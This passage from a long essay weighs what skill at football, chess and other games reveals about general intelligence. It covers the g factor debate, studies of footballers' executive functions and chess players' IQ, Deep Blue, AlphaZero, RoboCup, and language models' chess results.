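ragintumbleweed was not persuaded, and pointed to a leading theory that divides intelligence into 10 broad abilities and more than 70 narrow ones. Dividing athleticism into 70 parts might help a coach, but dividing height into 70 parts seemed useless. Gwern agreed that narrower scores can improve a prediction. For example, he thought that people looking for future scientists should give more weight to spatial and mathematical questions. But he insisted that these scores add to what the general score predicts and don't replace it.

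Both sides accept that a general score is useful and that narrower ones add something. They disagree about which matters more at the very top, and examples of champions can't settle that. The decathlon comparison is right that a general score depends on people's choices. Someone had to write the decathlon's points table, and someone has to choose the questions in an IQ test, whereas nobody has to decide how much a centimetre of leg or neck should count towards height. How much those choices matter depends on the correlations, as with the two examiners who used different tests. Decathlon events all correlate positively, so the comparison is less damaging to IQ than it first appears.

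### A common factor without a common cause

If physical tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities, as in Thomson's model, they could share a common factor even without general athleticism. Three abilities are enough to produce such a factor.

Assume that balance, acceleration and leg strength are completely independent, and that a person either has each one (1) or lacks it (0). Dribbling uses balance and acceleration, shooting uses balance and leg strength, and sprinting uses acceleration and leg strength. Each test score is the sum of the two abilities it uses. The eight possible players are:

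| Balance | Acceleration | Leg strength | Dribbling | Shooting | Sprinting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

If all eight are equally common, every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, because each pair shares one of its two abilities. A common factor would account for half of the variance in the scores, and the first principal component for two-thirds. Yet no ability contributes to all three tests. The total shows exactly how many abilities a player has, but not which ones.

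In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi simulated 1,000 people taking 11 tests, the number in one version of the Wechsler battery. The tests drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. A single factor described 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check gave no sign that more than one factor was needed. The 48% was unusually high by chance, and the average over 1,000 repetitions was 29%.

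He also points out that a general factor always appears when all the correlations are positive. When he generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, one factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. So if we already know that the tests correlate positively, we learn little more from finding a factor of that size.

Shalizi doesn't claim that the mind really consists of thousands of independent abilities. Real batteries such as the Wechsler fail the single-factor check that his simulated scores passed, so in that respect his model fits a single g too well. He also doesn't claim to have shown that no single cause exists. He compares factor analysis to a stopped clock, which may show the right time but gives you no reason to think it does.

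Shalizi's argument would go too far if it implied that anything with many components is unreal. In *G Factor Thoughts*, a reply to Shalizi, jordantgh imagines giving people basketball tests and measuring the length of their legs, torso and head. The analysis would combine several variables into one factor, which would be height. We therefore can't tell whether a factor is real from the number of its components.

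Many separate causes can also act through one mechanism. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all warm a piece of metal, but how much it expands depends on its temperature, not on what heated it. Something similar may happen in the body. Anaemia, thin air and lung disease have little in common, but all of them slow a distance runner largely by reducing the oxygen that reaches the muscles. Similarly, a very large number of genes affect intelligence, but most of them could act through some shared property of the brain.

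To tell a single channel from several overlapping abilities, researchers would have to change something and see which scores move. If everything acts through one channel, every cause should affect the tests in the same proportions. If a better diet improves dribbling twice as much as sprinting, a new training plan should too. In the example with three abilities, improving balance would help dribbling and shooting but not sprinting, while improving acceleration would help dribbling and sprinting but not shooting. Correlations between test scores can't replace such experiments, and the biologists who studied the college decathletes concluded that the physical explanation for their positive correlations was still unknown.

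## Whether footballers and chess players do better on tests of thinking

Good footballers tend to be good at most football skills. That is evidence about general mental ability only if better players also do better on tests that don't involve football. Psychologists have given such tests to footballers and, for much longer, to chess players.

Most of the football studies measure executive functions, the mental processes people use to control their thoughts and actions when habit isn't enough. They include holding back a planned response, switching between rules and remembering what one has already tried. Executive functions overlap only partly with IQ. *Executive Functions Predict the Success of Top-Soccer Players* (Vestberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2012) reports that the ability to update information in memory correlates closely with IQ, but that holding back responses and switching quickly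 have little or no relation to it. A footballer could therefore do extremely well on some tests of executive function and have an ordinary IQ.

### Joining dots in Sweden

The main test in that study was design fluency. The player sees squares containing dots and has 60 seconds to join them with lines in as many different ways as possible. On the test's scale, the general population averages 10, with a standard deviation of 3.

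Vestberg and colleagues tested 57 Swedish players, 29 from the top men's and women's divisions and 28 from lower ones. Coaches picked players who were typical of their teams.

| | Average above the norm, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Men, top division | 1.93 |
| Women, top division | 1.76 |
| Men, lower division | 1.02 |
| Women, lower division | 1.12 |

The gap between the divisions is better evidence than the gap between players and the norm. Players in both divisions were serious footballers who took the test at their own training grounds with the same tester, and the gap between them remained after adjustment for age, position and education. The norm comes from an American sample, so a difference from it could reflect nationality or motivation as well as football.

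The researchers then counted the goals and assists that 25 of the men made from January 2008 to May 2010. After adjustment for age, position and division, these correlated at 0.54 with the men's 2007 design fluency scores. With so few players, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.79. Goals and assists also don't measure most of what a defender does, as Vestberg and colleagues acknowledge.

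The researchers take the result to suggest that executive functions help to cause success, but testing the players before counting their goals doesn't establish this. If years of good football improve design fluency, the players who were already better in 2007 would have had higher test scores that year and scored more goals afterwards, even if design fluency didn't help them score.

### Young players

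Most of the same team later tested 30 boys aged 12 to 19 at an elite Swedish academy. *Core executive functions are associated with success in young elite soccer players* (Vestberg, Reinebo and colleagues, 2017) reports that the boys averaged 0.86 standard deviations above the norm on design fluency and 0.49 above it on a memory task in which they had to say whether a playing card had appeared before.

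The boys also took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns that psychologists often use to estimate g. They were average, at about the 46th percentile. Allowing for the small sample, the true average for boys like these is unlikely to be much above the 55th percentile, provided the American norms suit Swedish teenagers. So the academy had selected boys who were very good at football and unusually good at design fluency, but no better than other boys at abstract reasoning. This is fairly direct evidence against treating football talent as a sign of general intelligence.

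A combined memory and design fluency score correlated at 0.55 with goals, and adjusting for the Raven's score, height and year of birth made almost no difference. But the analysis left out the 19 academy players who hadn't scored any goals, and it didn't adjust for position, although forwards get more chances to score than defenders.

Results from other countries are mixed. *Cognitive Functions in Elite and Sub-Elite Youth Soccer Players* (Huijgen, Leemhuis and colleagues, 2015) compared 47 Dutch boys in the top 0.5% for their age with 41 who were only in the top 12.5%. The elite boys were better at inhibition, switching and design fluency, but not at working memory or reaction time. A formula based on those three scores put 62.5% of the boys in the right group, compared with 53% if every boy had been called elite.

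The difference in design fluency disappeared when Huijgen and colleagues adjusted for training hours and type of school, but the other two differences remained. These results are hard to interpret because the groups' training hours hardly overlapped. The elite boys trained for 10.7 hours a week and the others for 2.9, with a standard deviation of about one hour in each group. The adjustment therefore relies on an estimate of how elite boys would have done on three hours a week, and there were no such boys to check it against.

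Baláková, Boschek and Skalíková (2015), in *Selected Cognitive Abilities in Elite Youth Soccer Players*, asked coaches in Prague and Pilsen to sort 91 players, all aged 13, into talented and less talented. The talented group did better on only one of 16 measures, predicting where a moving object would go, and had no advantage on Raven's. If there were no real differences, 16 independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result 56% of the time. But the boys all played for leading clubs, so range restriction may have hidden some real differences.

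*The Relationship Between Cognitive Functions and Sport-Specific Motor Skills* (Scharfen and Memmert, 2019) reports a much stronger correlation. Among 15 boys at a German academy, a combined score for attention and memory correlated at 0.61 with a combined score for sprinting and ball skills. With so few boys, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.86. Working memory correlated especially well with juggling a ball, at 0.73, whereas the Dutch study found no difference in working memory between better and worse players. The two studies used different tests, and neither was large enough to resolve the disagreement.

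Overall, the football studies lean towards a positive association. *Artificial Intelligence and Psychophysiological Monitoring for Integrated Performance Modeling in Elite Soccer* (2026) summarises a review of 15 of them. According to the review, inhibition, working memory and flexibility are linked to elite performance, but laboratory tests may not reflect match play well.

### 204 professionals and 124 controls

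Small samples are much less of a problem in *Decoding the elite soccer player's psychological profile* (Bonetti, Vestberg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 204 professionals, 153 from Brazil's top league and 51 from Sweden's, with a control group of 124 Brazilians who didn't play football. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Elite soccer players are good planners with mental versatility* reports that the players had higher average scores on all the cognitive tests. They were also more conscientious, extraverted and open to experience than the controls, and less neurotic and agreeable. Among the Brazilian professionals, those with better memories completed more dribbles.

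The researchers trained a neural network on the personality and cognitive scores, and it distinguished players from non-players with 97% accuracy. A psychologist still couldn't reliably spot a footballer in the general population from a set of test results, because elite players are rare. If 100 men in a million were elite players, a network that was right about 97% of players and 97% of everyone else would flag 97 of the players and about 30,000 other men. Only about one flagged man in 310 would be a player.

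In *Why "decoding the elite soccer player's psychological profile" fails to score*, Musculus, Araújo and colleagues (2025) objected that the study should have compared professionals with weaker footballers. Professionals and non-players lead very different lives, and any of those differences might affect the scores. They added that testing people once can't show whether mental ability helped the players succeed or years of training raised their ability, and that the network might have fitted quirks of this sample.

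Bonetti, Vestberg and colleagues wrote in *Reply to Musculus et al* (2025) that earlier work had already compared stronger and weaker players, and that they had used a standard method to guard against overfitting. They said that they didn't claim that their data showed causation and that prediction wasn't their main aim. Predrag Petrovic, who led the project, had made a bolder claim in Karolinska Institutet's *Good footballers are quick-witted but not always agreeable*, saying that using the results to help select players would make selection fairer, because clubs tend to choose the biggest and strongest children. He added that results from established professionals might not carry over to young players.

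### The schooling of the controls

In *Revisiting the cognitive advantages of professional soccer players*, Fitzgerald, Jakobsson and Brodeur (2026) made the more specific criticism that the controls averaged 8.01 years of schooling, compared with 10.1 for Brazilians aged 25 or over. Bonetti and colleagues had deliberately chosen controls with little schooling to match the players, who averaged 8.74 years.

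Fitzgerald and colleagues argue that this kind of matching can create a difference in test scores. A promising player often leaves school early because it clashes with training, while other boys who leave at the same age are more likely to have found school difficult. In an extreme case, 20% of all boys struggle at school, and the only boys who leave early are those who struggle and those who play football. Then 20% of the footballers would have struggled, the same as in the whole population, compared with all of the controls who left at the same age. The footballers would do better on mental tests even if football had nothing to do with mental ability.

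Bonetti, Vestberg and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Fitzgerald et al*, say there is no evidence that their controls left school for this reason. They point out that the controls averaged about 10, the norm, on the executive tests, and that controls with more education would have introduced a larger bias, since education is associated with higher scores. They also dispute the national figure because it dates from 2024, after they collected their data, and schooling in Brazil has been rising. The figure also includes women, who have more schooling on average, whereas everyone in the study was male.

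The gap in schooling is therefore probably smaller than two years, though nobody has published the right figure for comparison. The controls' average of 10 makes it less likely that they were an especially weak group. But the norm comes from about 1,750 Americans, so it doesn't show how Brazilian men in general would have scored. Men released by professional academies as teenagers would make better controls, because football had interrupted their schooling too.

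Fitzgerald and colleagues also made a comparison that didn't need the controls, between the 23 of the 51 Swedish professionals who had played for national teams and the 28 who had not. They adapted the neural network to identify the internationals from cognitive scores alone. It was right 53% of the time, slightly less than the 54.9% that would result from labelling every player a non-international. The internationals had higher averages on nine of the ten measures, but only one difference, on part of a colour-and-word test, was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

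Bonetti and colleagues answer that a comparison within the elite is irrelevant because their study was about how professionals differ from the general population, and that 51 players are too few to detect subtle differences. They are right that the Swedish result doesn't refute a difference between professionals and everyone else. But in their reply to Musculus and colleagues, they had cited earlier work in which internationals outperformed other players, and according to Fitzgerald and colleagues, the Swedish data came from that work. The result also matters to clubs that want to use the tests, because they have to choose between good players.

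The other objection is statistical. Bonetti and colleagues had described one table as comparing players with the comparison groups, but the computer code compared the players' scores with a fixed value of 10. Fitzgerald and colleagues say that nothing in the study justified 10 as the average for comparable Brazilians or Swedes. Bonetti and colleagues admitted the error in wording and published a correction, but they defend the analysis because psychologists use this norm worldwide. The table still shows that the players scored well above an American average, but this is a weaker finding than scoring above comparable people in their own countries.

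Footballers' advantage on design fluency also appeared in a 2012 comparison of Swedish divisions, so it doesn't depend on the Brazilian controls. The size of the advantage is much less certain, and nobody has shown that it extends to reasoning.

### Chess and reasoning

Individual studies disagree about whether chess players do better on intelligence tests, although chess might seem a more promising measure of intelligence than football. It requires no speed or balance, and ratings based on tournament results measure skill precisely. A 1927 study found no difference in general intelligence between eight grandmasters and people who didn't play, but elite young Belgian players in a 1992 study scored about one standard deviation above average on the non-verbal half of an IQ test.

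Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill*, combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. They found these average correlations with chess skill:

| Ability | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | 0.24 |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 |
| Processing speed | 0.24 |
| Knowledge and comprehension | 0.22 |
| Numerical ability | 0.35 |
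| Verbal ability | 0.19 |
| Visual and spatial ability | 0.13 |

All of these correlations are positive, which contradicts a claim by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two co-authors that IQ has no correlation with expert performance in fields such as chess. They are also small, since a correlation of 0.24 explains about 6% of the variance. The low figure for visual and spatial ability is surprising, because several researchers had expected this ability to help players picture positions several moves ahead.

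The correlation with reasoning was 0.32 in young samples and 0.11 in adult ones. It was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked players. Ericsson had predicted a fall of this kind because he thought that ability matters to beginners, but that experts gradually build up specialised ways of thinking that make it unnecessary.

Range restriction could explain the lower correlation among ranked players. If their chess skill varies half as much as in a wider group, the standard correction raises their correlation from 0.14 to 0.27, not far from the 0.32 for unranked players. So the lower correlation isn't good evidence that reasoning stops mattering to experts. Researchers could test Ericsson's idea better by following the same people for years as they improve.

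### From chess skill to IQ

A correlation gives a simple rule for prediction when both scores are in standard deviations. The expected score on one test is the correlation multiplied by the score on the other. For a player who is four standard deviations above average at chess, the expected score for reasoning is

0.24 × 4 = 0.96

standard deviations above average. At 15 IQ points to a standard deviation, that is 14.4 points, or an IQ of about 114.

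The player ranks about one in 30,000 at chess, but an IQ of 114 is not unusual. Most of what makes someone exceptional at chess, such as practice and an early start, does little to raise their score on a reasoning test. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a study in which players who started by age 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who started later.

The figure of 114 is also only an average. IQs among players this good would have a standard deviation of about 14.6, only slightly less than the 15 in the general population. About 95% would fall between 86 and 143, and roughly one in six would be below 100.

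The calculation assumes that the relationship is a straight line all the way up to four standard deviations, where researchers have tested very few people. It also assumes that 0.24 is the right correlation for the player in question. Using the other averages for reasoning gives different answers:

| Correlation | Samples it comes from | Expected IQ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | Adults | 107 |
| 0.14 | Ranked players | 108 |
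| 0.24 | All | 114 |
| 0.32 | Young or unranked players | 119 |

The estimate of 114 also depends on the assumption that the average chess player has an IQ of 100. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017) that chess players are about half a standard deviation above non-players in overall cognitive ability. If "average at chess" means average among people who play, the starting point should be about 107.5, which raises the estimate to 122. This reading would better fit most of the studies Burgoyne and colleagues combined, because people who have never played have no rating.

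### Kasparov's scores

Websites that list celebrities' IQs often put Kasparov's at 190. Riot IQ's *What is Garry Kasparov's IQ?*, a page from a company that sells IQ tests, says that nobody has produced a test to support that number. When the German magazine Der Spiegel arranged professional tests for him in Baku in 1987, he scored 135 on a set of tests that the psychologist Hans Eysenck had assembled and 123 on an advanced version of Raven's.

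A score of 135 would put Kasparov in about the top 1% of the population, which gives some support to Alexander's reading of it. But the score can also be used to argue that abilities are separate, because tens of millions of people would score higher than Kasparov, who was the best chess player in the world.

Both readings are compatible with a correlation of 0.24. If Kasparov was the best of a billion people, he was about six standard deviations above average at chess. His expected IQ would then be about 122, or 129 if the starting point is 107.5. His two scores are close to these, but the spread around the prediction is so wide that a score of 105 or 145 would hardly have been surprising either. One man's results aren't enough to determine which correlation is right, but they suggest that the 190 was a guess by people who assumed the best chess player must have nearly the highest IQ.

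Der Spiegel also tested his memory for chess. He saw five positions briefly and correctly recalled 117 of the 120 pieces. This tested his chess knowledge as well as his memory, so the result is much weaker evidence of how well he would remember a shopping list.

### Whether chess lessons make people cleverer

*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) points out two possible explanations if chess players reason better than other people. People with more ability may do better at chess, or playing chess may increase ability. The prediction of an IQ of 114 works equally well under either explanation. A school considering chess lessons needs to know which is true, because only the second would benefit its pupils outside chess.

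The second explanation requires transfer, which is improvement on one task that comes from learning another. Psychologists call it far transfer when the two tasks have little in common, as with chess and school mathematics. The usual argument for far transfer from chess is that playing strengthens a pupil's memory, concentration and reasoning, and that the pupil then does better at other tasks that use them.

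Even a careful comparison of players with non-players can't test this argument. *The effect of chess on cognition* (2024) compared 19 players with 19 similar non-players on 27 measures and found a significant difference on one, a test of judging the angles of lines. With 27 comparisons, one or two such results would be likely by chance. With so few people, the study would also have missed a true difference of half a standard deviation on any one measure about two times out of three. Even if it had found large differences, it couldn't have shown whether chess caused them.

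Researchers have to decide who gets the chess lessons. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* makes this point and describes two experiments with an active control group, meaning pupils who take up some other new activity. Without such a group, researchers might attribute to chess an improvement that came from pupils enjoying the novelty or getting more attention from an adult.

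Sala and Gobet call the evidence for far transfer negative, based on studies of training in chess, music and working memory. Music lessons have not raised children's cognitive ability or school results, and working memory exercises have not raised overall cognitive ability. These results are relevant to chess because they also bear on the idea that practising a demanding activity strengthens the mind in general. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* says that far transfer does happen, but rarely and with minimal effects.

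Much less evidence of this kind exists for football. Petrovic thinks that most of the players' characteristics are innate and respond only slightly to training, but studies that test players once can't confirm this. The case against large benefits is stronger for chess. The best players in a school chess club are likely to be somewhat above average at mathematics, but there is little reason to expect that joining the club would improve other pupils' marks.

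## What winning at a game shows about a machine's other abilities

People who are good at chess tend to reason slightly better than average. Early AI researchers expected the link between chess skill and reasoning to be far closer in machines. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written one of the first chess programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Newell was still hopeful in 1973. In a passage that Chollet quotes, he listed what people were known to do when they play chess, including planning, evaluating, redefining the problem and several kinds of learning. These researchers assumed that a program would need the same abilities.

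Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program that played only chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue proved him wrong in May 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Its basic design, a search function combined with an evaluation function, was older than any of these predictions. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing.

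The evaluation function turns a position into a number. Programmers choose the features that matter, such as material and king safety, and give each one a weight, and the function adds up the results. Suppose an extra knight adds 3 points to a player's score and each open line towards that player's king subtracts half a point. If White has an extra knight but two open lines towards White's king, the position scores 3 − (2 × 0.5) = 2 in White's favour.

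The search function looks ahead, on the assumption that both players will pick what is best for them. Suppose White has two possible moves and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | Score after one reply | Score after the other | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +4 | −1 |
| B | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

White should play B, because Black would answer A with the reply that leads to −1. If the program has already examined B, it can drop A as soon as it finds the −1, without looking at Black's other reply.

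Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, according to *Deep Blue*, a history on IBM's website. After Kasparov won their 1996 match 4–2, IBM hired more grandmasters to advise the team and improved the evaluation function. Hsu (1999), one of the designers, writes in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that the team also changed some of the weights between games of the 1997 match. Engineers therefore made at least some of Deep Blue's adjustments to its opponent, while Kasparov had to make his own.

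After the 1996 match, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue couldn't say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. (It can't, because bishops move diagonally.) Deep Blue could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, that a reasoner who can step back from the game is far more adaptable than one who can't. Kasparov did this to win in 1996, working out where Deep Blue was weak and exploiting it. Davis expected that a later program might be too strong for this to help, as happened the next year. If Davis was right about adaptability, Hofstadter was wrong mainly about chess, which turned out not to require the ability he cared about.

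Hofstadter came to a similar view. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said during the 1996 match. He concluded that a machine could play chess without deep thought, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings, but not that Kasparov was a shallow thinker. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he said more bluntly in a later interview, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*.

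### What Deep Blue was good for afterwards

IBM says that Deep Blue's architecture has been widely used in financial modelling, and that it has helped drug companies and people who search large databases for patterns. But Schaul and colleagues answer "well, no" to the argument, which researchers used to make, that serious progress at chess would yield techniques for real-world problems.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. IBM is describing a way of building computers that do many calculations at once. A bank can use that design, but it has no use for Deep Blue's strength at chess or its weights for pawns and open lines. IBM also has a commercial reason to overstate the machine's influence.

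The search method needs conditions that chess provides. The program has an exact list of legal moves and complete information about the board, and it can calculate the exact result of a move with very little computation. Looking ahead 36 billion times would be much harder or impossible if any of these conditions were missing, and all of them are missing when a doctor chooses a treatment.

### One method, three champions

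Deep Blue's approach did not work well for Go, mainly because Go has many more possible moves than chess and nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. Plaat recalls that experts still thought top-level play was at least ten years away when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

DeepMind's next step, AlphaZero, matters more for judging generality because it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero was given the rules but no human games to copy, and learned for itself what makes a position good.

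AlphaZero uses a neural network that looks at a position and makes two guesses. One is a probability for each move, and the other is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then explores the moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, using the network's guesses to judge where they lead. The program plays both sides of a game this way, and the finished game shows how the guesses should change. For each position, training tries to reduce

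(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where *z* is the actual result, *v* is the guess at it, *p* is the network's probability for each move, *π* is how much the search favoured that move, and *θ* stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. If the network guessed 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the guess upwards. If the network gave a move a 30% chance but the search ended up favouring it 70% of the time, the second term pushes 30% towards 70%. The last term, scaled by a constant *c*, discourages extreme values in the network. Better guesses make the next search better, and the better search then supplies better targets for the guesses.

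The trained programs played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so its judgement of which moves to examine must have been much better. It passed Stockfish after four hours of training, but that figure understates how much practice it needed, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at the time. One chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many.

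Silver and colleagues used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but they trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The chess copy takes a board of 64 squares as input and outputs chess moves, so it cannot process a Go board, which has 361 points. DeepMind produced three systems, each about as narrow as Deep Blue, and a general method for training others.

This is an advance on Deep Blue, which engineers would have had to rework by hand if the rules changed. AlphaZero's developers could change the rules and train a new copy. In 2020, DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik did this for several variants of chess, including one without castling. But only the developers can use this flexibility, because a copy that has finished training can't start learning something else on its own.

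In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero's method to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers used throughout computing. Chollet's 2019 statement that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games is therefore out of date. The researchers first had to turn the problem into a single-player game with exact rules and an automatic score, and then train a new network. So the method can work outside board games when people can describe a problem in that form and a computer can easily practise it a very large number of times. AlphaZero's training on each board game consisted of 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions in each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions.

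### Robots on a football pitch

Football is much harder for a machine than chess or Go. In those games, the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức explains in *Robot Trung Quốc thống trị RoboCup, nhắm World Cup 2050*, the board hardly changes and a player can see everything on it. A football robot has to pick out the ball, its teammates and its opponents while some of them are out of sight. It also has to work out where it is, choose what to do, and then run, turn, pass or shoot without falling over.

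Reaction delay makes it harder for a robot to kick a moving ball. If the ball is rolling at two metres a second and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to see it and start moving, the ball will be 60 centimetres from where the robot saw it. The robot has to aim for where the ball will be, and it also has to balance on one leg while it kicks. A five-year-old who can't play chess can do this reasonably well.

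RoboCup, an annual robot competition, held its first tournament in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its goal is to build a team of robots that can beat the human world champions at football by 2050.

In 2024 Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at DeepMind published a way of teaching one-against-one football to humanoid robots about half a metre tall. In simulation, one network learned to get up off the ground and another learned to score against a weak opponent. The researchers then trained a single network to combine the two skills while it played against earlier versions of itself, much as AlphaZero had done. They varied friction and other physical details at random so that the network wouldn't depend on quirks of the simulator, then put it into real robots with no further training. The robots walked 181% faster than under a hand-written program, got up in 63% less time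 and kicked the ball 34% faster. However, a tracking system around the pitch supplied the positions of the ball and the opponent, so the robots hardly needed vision of their own.

Humanoid football has since become a proper team game. In July 2026, Tsinghua University beat China Agricultural University 6–2 in the humanoid final in Incheon, South Korea (Yang, 2026, *Chinese team successfully defends RoboCup Humanoid title*). Tsinghua had also won the year before, in Brazil. The robots make their own decisions during play, and people only pass on the referee's commands (Saklani, *Move over, Messi! Robot footballers thrill crowds*). The tournament also included the first match between two full teams of 11 humanoids, one from Bremen and one from Leipzig (Smith, 2026, *First 11 vs 11 humanoid soccer game played at RoboCup 2026*).

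A RoboCup win now shows less about a team's hardware than it once did. Most teams used to build their own robots, so a team could win because its robots were sturdier. Kiến Thức reports that Tsinghua repeatedly missed out on the title because of hardware faults. In 2026, 38 teams used robots from one Chinese company, Booster Robotics. Its T1 model is 1.18 metres tall, weighs about 30 kilograms and has 23 movable joints. Both finalists used the T1, so the 6–2 score in the final is little evidence of who can build a good robot. Most of the difference presumably came from software for seeing, deciding and working together.

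Global Times' *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title as embodied AI in sports draws global attention* (2026) quotes Booster Robotics at length on how mature its machines are, but also cites experts who say robots remain far behind human players overall.

A robot team that beat the world champions in 2050 would be better evidence of general intelligence than Deep Blue was, because football takes more kinds of ability. A system that can track a moving ball in a crowd could probably also track parcels in a warehouse, and RoboCup's organisers expect uses like this in logistics and industry. But chess showed that a machine can win by a shortcut. People win football matches with anticipation, teamwork and tactics partly because no human can reliably score from the halfway line. A robot that could do so might win with very poor tactics and still be unable to do anything off the pitch.

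### Language models at the chessboard

The programs discussed so far were built to play a game and could do little else. With large language models, we can test the reverse inference, from broad ability to skill at games. These models can write essays, translate and solve mathematics problems, so if broad ability brings skill at games, they should also play well.

Language models mostly failed to win at chess in 2025. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested how well they reason and follow instructions during a game. The best model it rated reached 758 on a scale matched to chess.com, about the level of an average online player. Reasoning models did best, while the others struggled to do better than break even against an opponent that moved at random. Another 35 models scored 0% against the random opponent, and they lost every game by making too many invalid actions or taking too many turns of conversation,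 rather than by checkmate.

Reasoning models have higher chess ratings and also do better at mathematics and programming, so the ratings follow other scores to some extent. But the ratings are surprisingly low for models that are so good at mathematics. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, got 74% on a hard American school mathematics competition with one attempt at each problem. A teenager who could do that would probably beat an average online chess player after a few months of practice.

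*ChessArena* (2025) gives a ranking that shows how much depends on the conditions. These are some of the entries:

| Rank | Player | Given a list of legal moves? | Answers that were legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maia-1100 | No | 100% |
| 2 | o3 | No | 47.3% |
| 5 | Qwen3-8B-Chess | Yes | 99.6% |
| 7 | GPT-4.1 | Yes | 95.6% |
| 24 | Random player | Yes | 100% |
| 28 | Qwen3-8B-Chess | No | 69.3% |

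Maia-1100, a small chess program that imitates fairly weak human players, finished above every language model. Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small language model with extra chess training, ranked above the much larger general model GPT-4.1 when both had a list of legal moves. Without the list, it fell 23 places and finished below a player that moves at random. Its high rank came from a little specialised training and a test that supplied the legal moves, so we would learn almost nothing from that rank about the model's other abilities.

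The low scores are ambiguous too, because a model can score badly mainly through errors in notation rather than poor chess. Most of o3's failures were answers that the software couldn't read, and only 1.6% of its answers were readable but illegal moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that GPT-5 with moderate reasoning wrote its move in an unreadable form 0.07% of the time, compared with 14.4% for Claude Opus. If a player forfeits at the first unreadable move, and such errors occur at random, the chance of getting through a 40-move game is 97% at the lower rate and 0.2% at the higher one.

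Language models have almost the opposite abilities to Deep Blue's. They can explain checkmate and why a bishop stays on its own colour, then suggest an illegal move. Machines can have either knowledge of chess or skill at choosing moves without the other. In people the two go together, because nobody becomes a strong player without picking up the rules and vocabulary.

These tests cover models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may play much better. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 well enough to finish most of them, which would have seemed very unlikely judging by chess results a year earlier. It is also unclear how much poor chess would matter in practice, since a model that can write software can write a chess program that will soon play better than the model does.

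### Writing the robot's code

Richardson said that GPT-4 would score zero on the physical part of his football test. One reader replied in 2023 that if the next language models could handle images as well as text, it wouldn't take much effort to have them write the code for football-playing robots, and that they would then do pretty well on FQ.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in August 2025 trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. They worked in two teams of four, and only one team could use Claude. Both teams had to connect a laptop to the robot, get data from its sensors, write a program to steer it, and finally write one that would make it find and fetch the ball without anyone steering it.

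The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its ball was green, so it trained its robot to look for green balls, which worked until someone put the ball on green artificial grass. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the first team used, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck at connecting to the robot.

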